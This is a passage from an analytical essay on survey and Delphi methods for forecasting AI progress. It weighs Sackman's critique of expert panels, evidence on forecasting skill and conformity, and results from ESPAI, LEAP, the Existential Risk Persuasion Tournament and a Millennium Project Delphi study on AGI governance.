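Even if everyone answered, critics could object that AI researchers have a stake in their field seeming important. Sackman made this complaint about Delphi panels because he thought their members were likely to be promoters of the subject under study. A researcher who predicts that machines will soon outperform people at everything strengthens the case for hiring and funding AI researchers. Payment and reminders do not address this objection, and neither does the calculation above.

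AI Impacts at least avoids the fault of the asbestos panel. It invites every author it can reach instead of choosing among them, and no respondent can expect to gain much from one anonymous answer among thousands. The members of the asbestos panel had taken money from companies that would have to pay for a stricter limit, so they had a clear interest in opposing it. The interests of AI researchers are less clear. Forecasts of early dates may attract money, while a high probability of extinction may attract regulation but also makes the field seem important.

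If self-interest makes researchers' dates too early, people outside the field should give later ones. LEAP allows a test of this, because its superforecasters were not selected for work in AI. Their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The test is limited because the experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and the superforecasters may have relied on what AI researchers say. Still, it gives no sign that self-interest made the experts' dates too early. It does not address whether people who publish AI papers are the right experts to ask.

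## What makes a respondent an expert

A survey organiser who calls people experts may mean that they know a field well, that they predict events accurately, or that readers will trust what they say. Many people have only one of these qualities. A cardiologist knows a great deal about the heart but may not be able to predict when surgeons will abandon a particular operation. A bookmaker may forecast elections well without having studied politics, and readers may trust a famous physicist on subjects he has never worked on.

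Publications, degrees and years of work are good evidence of knowledge, but forecasting skill shows only in a record of past forecasts. Atanasov (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, defines forecasting skill as "the tendency to display consistently strong relative performance on forecasting tasks". Researchers measure it over many questions, because anyone can be lucky on a few. They usually score each answer with a formula such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 50 per cent scores 0.25.

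Knowledge contributes to forecasting skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 geopolitical events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others. Political knowledge helped predict who the better forecasters were, but so did reasoning ability, open-mindedness, training in probability, working in a team, time spent deliberating and how often people revised their forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) similarly distinguishes forecasting from tasks that depend entirely on subject knowledge.

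### The expert halo effect

Sackman thought that readers of Delphi studies trusted the panels' forecasts because of the panelists' standing. He called this the expert halo effect. In questionnaire research, a halo effect occurs when an attractive or unattractive feature influences a respondent's judgement, as when people give an early date to an invention they would like to have. According to Sackman, the word "expert" had this effect on everybody involved in a Delphi study. The director gained prestige from the panel, the panelists belonged to "a kind of mutual admiration society", and the client felt safe relying on so many authorities.

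It is reasonable to trust the panelists' knowledge, but a mistake to trust their forecasts when nobody has checked how well they forecast. Sackman found that Delphi reports seldom gave readers a way to judge even the panelists' knowledge. The APA committee wanted test designers who relied on experts to describe the experts' qualifications and experience, and Sackman could not find a Delphi study that did so in any detail. RAND sometimes measured expertise by asking panelists to rate their own competence. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, used such ratings to calculate a group answer.

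Sackman also doubted that anybody could be an expert on the events that many Delphi items describe. Forecasting the social effects of a new technology may require knowledge of economics, law, psychology and medicine as well as engineering, and he compared the panelists to the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant. But if no individual knows enough, an organiser has good reason to consult a panel of people who know different things, provided they can pass on what they know.

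He did not measure the halo effect. Clients may have relied on Delphi forecasts, whoever was on the panel, because they had nothing better. A researcher could test for the effect by giving two random groups of planners the same forecast, telling one group that it came from experts and the other that it came from students, and comparing how much weight each group gave it.

### When experts and laymen give similar answers

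Sackman suspected that the panelists' standing didn't come with forecasting skill, and proposed that any reasonably informed group would produce much the same Delphi forecasts as a panel of experts. If the panelists did have that skill, the halo effect of their standing would do little harm.

The idea came from his teaching. Over several years he asked graduate students in a course on computers and society to guess the order in which Gordon and Helmer's automation and science events would happen. Each student then calculated the rank correlation between this order and the order of the panel's median dates. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In classes of about a dozen students, the median correlation was consistently about 0.70.

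Sackman did not claim that this was a proper experiment. The students ranked the events about six years after the panel did, when a few of the earliest events might already have happened or looked imminent. He had not put the events in random order, so the list itself may have given the students clues. A rank correlation also ignores the dates. If a panel expects three inventions in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and students expect them in 1990, 2030 and 2090, the correlation is 1, although the groups are ninety years apart on the last invention. Common sense is often enough to get the order right. For example, someone who is not a computer scientist can guess that companies will invest ten times as much in process-control computers before a machine scores above 150 on an IQ test.

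Bedford's study of home communication services at Bell Canada compared 25 housewives with 26 experts in communications, consumer behaviour, sociology and futurism. He reported "remarkably few differences" between their answers. Sackman considered this probably the most relevant evidence for his hypothesis. But the housewives may have been laymen only about the technology, since people who run a home know something about which services a household would use.

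The two groups were also small. If the dates in each group had a standard deviation of 15 years, which is modest for a long-range forecast, the two averages would have to be more than eight years apart for the difference to be significant on a standard test. A real difference of five years would usually go undetected.

Reisman and colleagues found in 1969 that laymen and experts gave similar ratings to 250 packages of social services offered by Jewish agencies in Cleveland. These were judgements of value, so no later event could prove either group right. In their 1938 studies, Cantril and McGregor asked more than 600 respondents between them for predictions. They found no significant differences between students and teachers or between laymen and professionals, and concluded that people's predictions about society largely followed their attitudes. But McGregor's respondents gave very different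 estimates of Communist Party membership after he showed them the figures for earlier years. His professionals may have predicted like everyone else because they knew no more of the relevant facts.

These studies found only that experts' and laymen's answers were correlated, or that a test had detected no difference between them, so one group could still be more accurate. Sackman's conclusion would follow if the two groups had given identical forecasts, because they would then be equally accurate.

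### When researchers checked the answers

A few studies compared forecasts with what happened. Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick gave 26 people, ranging from laymen to senior professionals, a questionnaire about 152 social and technological events, and tested their general knowledge of science and social problems. The better-informed half got 56 per cent of their short-term predictions right, and the other half 50 per cent. Sackman dismissed the difference as small and not statistically significant.

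Whether the six-point gap is significant depends on whether one counts people or predictions. With 13 people in each half, it may look like chance. But if everyone answered every question, each half made nearly 2,000 predictions, and if these were all independent, the gap would be almost four times its standard error. They were not independent, because people with similar knowledge tend to make the same mistakes, so the evidence for a real difference is stronger than the number of people suggests but weaker than the number of predictions suggests. Dalkey's account of RAND's early research on prediction, which probably refers to this study, contradicts Sackman. Dalkey wrote that background knowledge had a "small but significant" influence on success, and that the advantage largely disappeared when the researchers combined individual answers into group predictions.

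Campbell's 1966 doctoral dissertation compared two graduate seminars that forecast 16 economic indicators, one of which had older members with more experience of professional forecasting. Across the groups that used Delphi and those that did not, the experienced seminar was more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10, with two ties. Sackman counted this as support for his hypothesis because the result fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Yet if experience made no difference, the experienced seminar would win at least 20 of 30 comparisons only about 5 per cent of the time. The test was also weak, since a group that would win 60 per cent of such comparisons in the long run would pass the usual threshold less than one time in five. The indicators were partly related to each other, as Sackman pointed out, so the 30 comparisons provide less evidence in either direction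 than their number suggests.

Sackman also used two findings about confidence to argue that expertise makes little difference. Campbell found that people who rated themselves as more confident did not forecast more accurately. Dalkey expected his students' self-ratings to identify a more accurate subgroup, but they did not. But Dalkey's respondents were all students answering general-knowledge questions, so he had no experts to compare them with. His result shows that people are poor judges of how much they know compared with others, which is a good reason not to choose a panel by self-rating.

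Sackman left out the other half of Dalkey's finding, that when a whole group rated its competence on a question highly, its median answer tended to be more accurate. Dalkey and Brown (1971) confirmed this with real forecasts in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. They asked 151 students to predict demographic, economic and political figures up to about six months ahead, and could later check 32 of the 40 questions. The correlation between a group's average self-rating and its error was −0.60, stronger than the −0.46 for general-knowledge questions. An organiser may therefore be able to use self-ratings to decide which forecasts to trust, even if not which panelists.

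Dalkey, Brown and Cochran did select better subgroups by self-rating in a 1969 study, RAND's *The Delphi Method, III*. They compared only subgroups of at least seven people whose ratings did not overlap. Sackman objected that they had chosen these conditions after the fact and excluded many of their subgroups, which can make a chance result look like a real effect. The objection is fair, although requiring seven people was sensible because the median of two or three answers is erratic. The way to settle it was to test the same rule on new questions.

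RAND's experiments also showed that the right knowledge can greatly improve a group's answers. In one variation in *The Delphi Method, IV*, the organisers gave a group a relevant fact along with the usual feedback, and its answers became significantly more accurate. Dalkey and Brown report a 1969 series in which groups given an additional fact were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6 before they had it and 2.2 afterwards. The control groups improved only from 3.3 to 3.1.

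The best support for Sackman came two years after his report. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about technology with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Unlike Bedford's study, Wise's compared predictions with events over decades. One weakness is that people whose predictions survive for a historian to find are unlikely to be typical laymen.

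Sackman was therefore right that credentials are a poor guide to forecasting accuracy, but wrong to treat the small advantages in these studies as no advantage. He also had no evidence that everyone forecasts equally well. The later tournament showed that some people are reliably better, although an organiser has to check their forecasting records to find them.

### AI researchers, superforecasters and the public

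AI Impacts invites people to take ESPAI because they have published at leading AI venues. This is good evidence that they know machine learning, or at least their own part of it, but not that they can forecast. Writing papers about image recognition gives a researcher little practice in assigning probabilities to dates and none in finding out years later how accurate those probabilities were. Forecasting HLMI also requires some idea of what nurses and lawyers do and what their work costs, and most machine-learning researchers know no more about that than anyone else.

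Specialists may even be at a disadvantage. An essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that experts often have the most difficulty estimating the pace of innovation, because if they knew how something would be done in future, they would already be doing it that way. A less expert person who assumes somebody will find a solution may do better. This would make experts' predicted dates too late, whereas a wish to promote their field would make them too early.

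With its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute can compare AI experts with superforecasters, whose skill is proven, and with the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these results from April and May 2026:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
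| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Impact of AI by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The figures for the year and the longest task are medians, and the impact figures are averages. The impact scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

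Superforecasters were close to the experts on technical progress and its impact, and both groups expected more than the public did. Sackman's hypothesis about informed laymen fits the superforecasters quite well but does not fit the public, whose median date for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts'. On personal relationships, which everyone has some experience of, the experts agreed with the public, and the superforecasters were less pessimistic than either.

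Superforecasters and experts may agree because knowledge and forecasting skill lead to the same answer, or because superforecasters read what experts write. When the institute first asked the impact question in the summer of 2025, the experts' average was 7.86 and the superforecasters' was 7.50. Nine months later, among people who answered both times, the superforecasters had moved up by 0.39 and the experts by 0.20, which halved the gap. The superforecasters could have been catching up with the experts or reacting more strongly to the same news.

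Only events can show which group forecasts better, and the question about the end of 2026 is an early test. It concerns the time horizons that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, calculates for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

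The public's median was therefore already too low, with more than seven months of the year left. Experts and superforecasters had forecast a little more, but the new record was within half an hour of both medians. If the record ends the year well above 3.5 hours, superforecasters will have been the closest group by six minutes, too small a margin to rank them above the experts. Most of the rise that all three groups expected over the rest of 2026 had happened before the survey closed. To learn whose forecasts deserve more weight, the institute needs to score the groups on many such questions after they resolve.

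### Privileged access to the future

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who work in science and technology studies at University College London, object to asking AI researchers for predictions at all. They argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts treated its respondents as "possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risks. They also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If that is right, a single median date hides the researchers' uncertainty, which is one of the most useful things they could tell the public.

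They instead propose asking researchers about their own field and concerns. In summer 2024 they surveyed people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

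This is consistent with the median 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster in ESPAI, because the questions are different. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, while another may give it a 1 per cent chance and worry about it most. But a reader who knows only the ESPAI figure could misjudge what researchers worry about.

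The complaint that ESPAI left no room for other risks is only partly fair. As Grace points out, half of its respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before the survey mentioned extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues praise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence for asking scientists to consider their own field, but one of the findings they quote is also a forecast, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

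Researchers know their own worries better than anyone else does, so asking about those worries avoids the problem of forecasting skill. But the answers give policymakers less help with timing. A minister deciding whether to retrain workers this year or in ten years needs some estimate of when the jobs will go, even a poor one.

Grace makes a similar argument in her defence of ESPAI. She concedes that researchers' guesses are "probably not a reliable forecast", and lists their inconsistency among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Individual answers vary so much that most of them must be far from correct, although she notes that this doesn't show whether the combined forecast is any good. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The first is to correct the belief that nobody in AI worries about extinction, which the survey can do whether or not researchers can forecast. The second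 is that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about what will happen. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

That argument holds only if researchers' knowledge improves their forecasts. The older studies suggest that knowledge gives a small advantage at most, and Dalkey found that combining answers removes much of it. An official's private hunch is also a poor baseline, because the official could ask superforecasters instead. Judging by the LEAP results, superforecasters would give much the same date for AGI as the experts.

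In ESPAI, the respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher probabilities of extinction than the rest. Sackman would have predicted such a small difference, but it is not evidence about how accurate the answers are.

Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and responding to them with more dedicated analysis, not acting on them directly. The evidence on expertise supports giving them about that much weight. But a reader told only a date and that thousands of AI researchers supplied it will probably give it more weight, which is the error Sackman's halo effect describes.

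## Feedback between rounds, consensus and conformity

After panelists in a Delphi study see the group's median, their answers usually move closer together. Sackman argued that this movement is mostly conformity.

Sackman called a consensus authentic if group members had educated one another, by adding information and arguing against each other's positions, until they understood the question better. He called it specious if they had mainly drifted towards a statistic. Two panels could reach the same median and range, one in each way. The difference matters to a client because an argument may bring in a fact that only one panelist knew, while imitation adds nothing to what the panel knew at the start.

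### Why later rounds are not independent

Averaging many judgements works because people make different mistakes. If some guess too early and others too late for unrelated reasons, their errors partly cancel. Judgements are independent when one person's error gives no clue to anybody else's. Suppose *n* people's answers all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

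σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

When the correlation ρ between panellists' errors is zero, the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, which approaches zero as the panel grows. When ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of σ², so a panel of any size is no more accurate than the average of ten independent people.

Sackman accepted that the first round of a Delphi study collects independent opinions. By the second round, every panelist has seen the same median forecast. If that median is ten years too late, everyone who moves towards it takes on part of the same error, which is why Sackman described the later rounds as "strictly correlated".

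Movement towards the median also makes a panel look more certain than it should, as it did with the invented panel of seven. If every panelist moves three eighths of the way to the median, their order does not change, so the median stays the same, but the interquartile range shrinks to five eighths of its former width. That is the typical narrowing in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. Anyone who treated the new answers as independent would credit a panel of 20 with the precision of about 51 people. The 1964 panels did not fit this example exactly, because some of their medians moved, but the narrowing alone is not evidence that the panelists had learned anything.

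Sackman also objected that an item accompanied by a median is a different item, so nobody can compare answers between rounds. This goes too far, because researchers often ask the same question before and after giving people information, to see how the information changes their answers. The comparison misleads only if the organiser presents the second set of answers as a fresh measurement.

### A light that did not move

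Sackman's main evidence came from social psychology. In 1936 Muzafer Sherif published experiments on an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to drift, sometimes by as much as 20 degrees, because the viewer has nothing to compare it with. Sherif asked people to estimate the movement, first alone and then in three sessions in groups of two or three, where they heard each other's estimates. By the last session the members of each group had settled close to a common figure. Sherif could also push the estimates up or down, for example by having the experimenter remark that people were underestimating the movement.

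Delphi panels also tend to stop converging after three or four rounds, a resemblance Sackman found striking. He thought panelists facing a vague question about the distant future were in much the same position as Sherif's viewers, with the organiser's summary in place of the other voices in the room. An organiser who chose which comments to pass on could steer a panel just as easily.

But Sherif's viewers had nothing to learn from one another, because the light was not moving and they were all subject to the same illusion. Delphi panelists often know different things. If a chemist predicts an invention for 2050 and then finds that most of an equally qualified panel put it around 1990, it is sensible to move to an earlier date unless the chemist has some reason to think the others overlooked a difficulty. Their answers are evidence too. Careful reasoners and people who simply follow the crowd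 would both converge, so Sherif's result can't show which of them a Delphi panel resembles.

His viewers also sat in the same room, which Delphi panelists don't. Dalkey had cited Solomon Asch's experiments on how groups distort individual judgement as a reason for making Delphi anonymous. Sackman was therefore criticising Delphi with the same kind of research that RAND had used to criticise committees. Anonymity spares panelists the embarrassment of disagreeing in front of colleagues, but they can still assume that the median of a group of experts is probably right. Sackman pointed out that they also know the organiser will publish a median as the best estimate.

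He also suspected that panelists conform out of fatigue. Someone whose answer falls outside the range has to write a justification, and a panel that hasn't converged may have to go through the same items again, so even stubborn panelists are tempted to give way. This explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on the light.

### Figures five times too large

The other experiment Sackman cited was McGregor's, on forecasts of the American Communist Party's membership. Of the people who saw the correct past figures, 83 per cent forecast between 30,000 and 40,000 members. McGregor also went back to the 246 people who had guessed without any figures and gave them past totals that he had multiplied by five. Of these, 76 per cent then forecast between 150,000 and 200,000, and fewer than 1 per cent gave a forecast in the range of the group with correct figures. Their average forecast was 172,000,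 against 35,100 for the people with correct figures.

Sackman treated the false figures as roughly equivalent to the feedback in a second Delphi round. They do show that people who know nothing about a subject will accept a wrong number as readily as a right one. But McGregor gave his participants what looked like a membership record, and relying on a record is different from conforming to a group. An honest Delphi organiser would have sent back the group's own first answers. Even that would have done harm here, because the lower quartile of those answers was already 100,000, nearly three times too high, and a group that converged on its median would have agreed on a figure at least that far off.

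### The pull of the median

RAND had more direct data on the question. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reported that the spread of answers fell with each round, mostly between the first and second, and that accuracy rose where it could be checked. His fuller 1969 report, which allows the two effects to be compared, found that the student groups' medians became more accurate on 89 of 220 general-knowledge questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

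If the students had merely moved part of the way to the median, the median would not have changed. Dalkey explained part of the improvement by comparing those who changed their answers with those who kept them. Those who kept their answers had usually been more accurate in the first round, so when the others moved towards the group, the group's average moved closer to the better answers. The feedback had therefore conveyed some useful information even though nobody had exchanged reasons, which is a good reply to Sackman's claim that such a consensus is merely specious.

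The same data also support him. How far a student moved depended much more on the distance from their first answer to the median than on its distance from the truth. Dalkey compared these effects to physical forces, a strong "pull of the median" and a weak pull of the true answer. Many students moved exactly to the nearest quartile. Most sessions didn't require anyone to justify an outlying answer, so these students can't all have been avoiding that extra work. They probably used the printed figures as targets.

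Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much, because their accuracy had not improved as much as their spread had narrowed. For a given amount of disagreement, the groups' errors were larger after feedback than before it. A narrow range in the first round is therefore better evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow range in the second. He suggested telling each person only where their answer stood in the distribution, for example that 80 per cent of the group had given lower answers, so that they would have no number to move towards.

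Sackman also cited Dalkey for the claim that a median alone produces as much consensus as a median with reasons. The experiment compared a group that received only medians and quartiles with a group that also received the reasons of people with outlying answers. Dalkey reported the effect on accuracy but not on the spread of answers, so Sackman claimed more than the result supports. Between the first and third rounds, the group with reasons improved on 8 of the 20 questions and got worse on 11, while the other group improved on 6 and got worse on 4. None of the changes was statistically significant, and Dalkey concluded only that the reasons had not helped. This is not very surprising, since the participants were students guessing at facts such as the number of telephones in Africa. Dalkey also warned that piling "opinion on opinion" might soon stop being useful, even if adding hard information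 would still help.

### The later experiments

Psychologists and forecasting researchers kept running such tests after the dispute over Sackman's report died down. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the averaged answers of people who had no contact with each other. They were less accurate in 2 studies and tied in 2. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and lost in 1, with 2 ties according to the review and 1 according to a later chapter by Rowe and Wright, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*.

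If Delphi had no advantage and each decided study were a coin toss, a score of at least 12 to 2 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. A score of at least 5 to 1 would occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the evidence that Delphi beats discussion groups is much weaker. That evidence also depends on how well the researchers ran the discussions. Sackman had complained that Dalkey picked his discussion leaders at random, and that Campbell, in his 1966 dissertation, gave his groups no leader and made them discuss each economic indicator for a fixed time. In Farquhar's 1970 study of software estimates, the face-to-face group did substantially better than Delphi.

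The 12-to-2 result is a problem for Sackman, because a panel whose members only moved toward its first median would be no more accurate than the average of its first answers. But panelists may also improve because they get a second chance to think. To separate this effect from that of feedback, researchers have asked control groups to answer again without feedback. Rowe and Wright concluded from studies of this kind in the 1980s that feedback was unnecessary or even harmful.

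Dalkey's own controls gave a different result. One group that answered again after a day without feedback improved on 9 questions and got worse on 9, and another that waited half an hour improved on 4 and got worse on 7. He then sent them the usual medians and quartiles and wrote that both groups showed definite improvement. According to his figures, only the second group did, improving on 9 questions and getting worse on 5, while the first improved on 6 and got worse on 6.

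Rowe and Wright offered a possible explanation for such mixed results. Most experimenters had used students, asked them almanac questions and sent back only averages, although the original method called for experts and for arguments from people with outlying answers. A student who has no idea of the diameter of Jupiter has little reason to keep a first guess, but the average of other students' guesses may be no better. Rowe and Wright admitted that, on a harsh reading, the studies had tested different techniques under a single name. According to an editorial note published with the 1999 review, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, there were also few validation studies, and these often left out the relevant conditions.

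In 1971 Jolson and Rossow compared panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, the panels' estimates became more accurate on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. This is roughly what one would expect if feedback helps people who can judge it and misleads the rest. It is only one study, but it suggests that Sackman's analogy with the light fits best where panelists know least, which may usually be the case for Delphi's longest-range forecasts.

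An experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996 comes closest to testing Sackman's distinction. Some participants answered again without feedback, others received averages, and others received reasons but no averages. Those given reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to be in the right direction. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright inferred that information influences people less than social pressure does but is more useful.

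Experiments disagree on whether sharing panelists' reasons improves accuracy. Dalkey found no benefit, but a 1974 study by Best found that adding reasons to averages could help. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommended collecting reasons from every panelist, since two people may give the same date on quite different grounds. They also advised organisers to stop when the answers were stable, even if the panel still disagreed, and thought it a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus.

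### Influence without a second round

ESPAI gives its respondents no feedback, so their answers resemble the first round of a Delphi study, the part Sackman was willing to call independent.

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may still have seen a median elsewhere. AI Impacts publishes the results of each edition, newspapers report them, and the 2023 invitation linked to earlier editions. A researcher who could not think of a date might easily borrow one. The pressure to conform would be weaker than in a Delphi study, because nobody asks people with unusual answers to explain themselves. But it would be hard to detect, because there is no record of what respondents believed before they saw the figure.

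The existing data suggest that few respondents copy a published date. If many did, the two answer formats would not produce such different dates for HLMI, and the forecast would not have moved by 13 years between the 2022 survey and the next edition. Colleagues, conferences and company announcements could still have shifted everyone's forecasts in the same direction.

Shared opinion of that kind would make the survey's large sample much less useful for forecasting. If the errors of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question had a correlation of only 0.1, their average would be about as accurate as that of ten independent people. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it need not come from conformity, since researchers who read the same papers and work on the same kind of system will tend to make the same mistakes even if they never hear each other's forecasts. The large sample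 is still useful for describing what researchers think, but it may be little better evidence of when HLMI will arrive than a small, varied panel.

An experiment could measure the effect of published medians without deceiving anyone. The 2023 survey produced two real dates for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, 2040 from one answer format and 2057 from the other. AI Impacts could show one random group the first date, another the second, and a third nothing, then ask all three the same question. If the first two groups gave similar answers, published medians would have little influence. If their answers differed by most of the 17 years, researchers' answers would depend heavily on whatever figure they had last read. A fourth group could receive some respondents' reasons without a date, to separate persuasion from imitation, much as Rowe and Wright did.

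LEAP needs such a test more than ESPAI does, because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes results while the same panel is still answering. The test would help explain why the gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters on the impact of AI has narrowed.

### A tournament in which nobody was persuaded

The same institute had earlier brought people together specifically to change each other's minds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 forecasters, a mix of superforecasters and experts, went through four stages. The institute rewarded them for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament thus had incentives for what Sackman called authentic consensus, which conventional Delphi lacked.

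Karger and colleagues (2023) found in *Forecasting existential risks* that the experts and superforecasters hardly converged on anything, although they had exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. They called this the most puzzling scientific result of the project. The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives the median expert's probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6 per cent and the median superforecaster's as 1 per cent. For a catastrophe, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

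Sherif's experiment would lead us to expect the opposite, but his subjects were judging the movement of a light, while the tournament's participants came from two groups with different kinds of expertise, and some had thought about the subject for years. The research that Sackman cited found conformity strongest where people had little information and little motivation. That describes a panelist hurrying through 207 items much better than someone who has spent four months arguing about extinction.

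Holding firm also doesn't show that the participants reasoned well. In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the result would be puzzling if participants had revised their beliefs methodically as evidence came in, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, in a field where events would not prove them wrong for a long time. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this account. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Showing them the real median would at least have corrected that mistake, so statistical feedback alone has some use even when it changes nobody's forecast.

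The organisers knew the danger of slow feedback. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), published a few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, because it takes so long to learn whether forecasts are accurate and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate on the short-run questions that have since resolved, so those questions have not settled the dispute.

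The institute tried again the following spring with a smaller project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, that brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. The two sides' probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI were about 20 percentage points apart, and participants looked for questions about the near future whose answers would bring them closer. One of the best they found would narrow the gap by about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median for this broader question was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Because the question covers milder outcomes as well as a longer period, it is hard to say how much of the original dispute was about timing. Still, the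 participants discovered this pattern of disagreement through discussion, and a single median for the whole group would have concealed it.

### A Delphi study on governing AGI

The Millennium Project, an international think tank founded in 1996, has run an actual Delphi study on AGI. Its *Future AI* (2026) draws on answers from 335 people in 65 countries and sets out 41 possible requirements for governing AGI worldwide and five models for an international institution. The organisers used a variant called Real-Time Delphi. As they explain in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the questionnaire stays open for weeks, and participants can revise their judgements as they see other people's arguments and new evidence.

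This design passes on participants' reasons, a practice Rowe and Wright's experiment supports, but it has no separate first round. People who join late can read earlier arguments before forming a view, so the organisers can't treat everyone's first answer as independent. To measure how much participants influenced each other, a researcher would need to know when each person answered, what was on the screen at the time, and how the answer changed afterwards. If late arrivals gave first answers closer to the current average than early ones did, that would suggest influence, although people who sign up late may also differ in other ways.

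The questions also differ from those in ESPAI, because whether a treaty should include a given requirement is a policy judgement that no later event will prove true or false. Dalkey proposed in 1969 that if a group was really estimating something when it made value judgements, its answers should converge after feedback, and similar groups should reach similar results. Convergence is a poor test by itself, because the answers of Sherif's viewers converged on a movement that never happened. Comparing separate groups is a better test, provided they have not seen each other's answers. The Millennium Project could have divided its 335 participants at random into two panels and checked whether both rated the same requirements highly.

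In its press release of 15 August 2026, the Millennium Project did not mention the Delphi survey or its 335 participants. It did mention 55 leading AI thinkers, whom it had interviewed for a separate part of the report. The interviews may well contain better arguments than the questionnaire, but evidence about feedback has to come from the survey's 335 participants.

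## Repeatability and accuracy of the forecasts

A forecasting method is reliable if a similar panel, answering the same questions under the same conditions, gives much the same dates. It is valid if the events happen at about those dates. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, if two Delphi panels in 1964 had both expected a machine to pass the IQ test by 1990, they would have agreed with each other but been about thirty years too early.

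An unreliable method, on the other hand, cannot be very accurate. Sackman stated this as a rule: a test cannot correlate more highly with outside events than it does with itself. He was right that there is a limit, but he set it too low. In the standard model of test scores, each answer *X* is the sum of a stable part *T* and a random error that changes with every repeat. The reliability *r*, which is the correlation between two repeats, equals the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *T*. The correlation between *X* and *T* is the square root of that share:

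corr(*X*, *T*) = √*r*

Events could in principle correlate perfectly with *T*, so the highest possible validity is √*r*, which is larger than *r*. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5 could have a correlation with events as high as 0.71.

### Dalkey's coefficients

The APA committee considered it essential to report reliability, and Sackman found that Delphi's organisers almost never did. In 1970 Sahr compared three Delphi studies from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, over some 50 pages without giving a single reliability figure. Dalkey was an exception, calculating split-half reliability coefficients in his 1969 experiments. They usually fell between 0.4 and 0.6, which Sackman called marginal for a useful questionnaire.

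A split-half coefficient normally compares people's scores on the odd-numbered questions with their scores on the even-numbered ones. Each half is shorter than the questionnaire, which lowers the coefficient, so psychologists usually adjust it with the formula 2*r*/(1 + *r*). If Dalkey's figures of 0.4 and 0.6 were unadjusted, they would become 0.57 and 0.75 for the full set of questions, which is less marginal.

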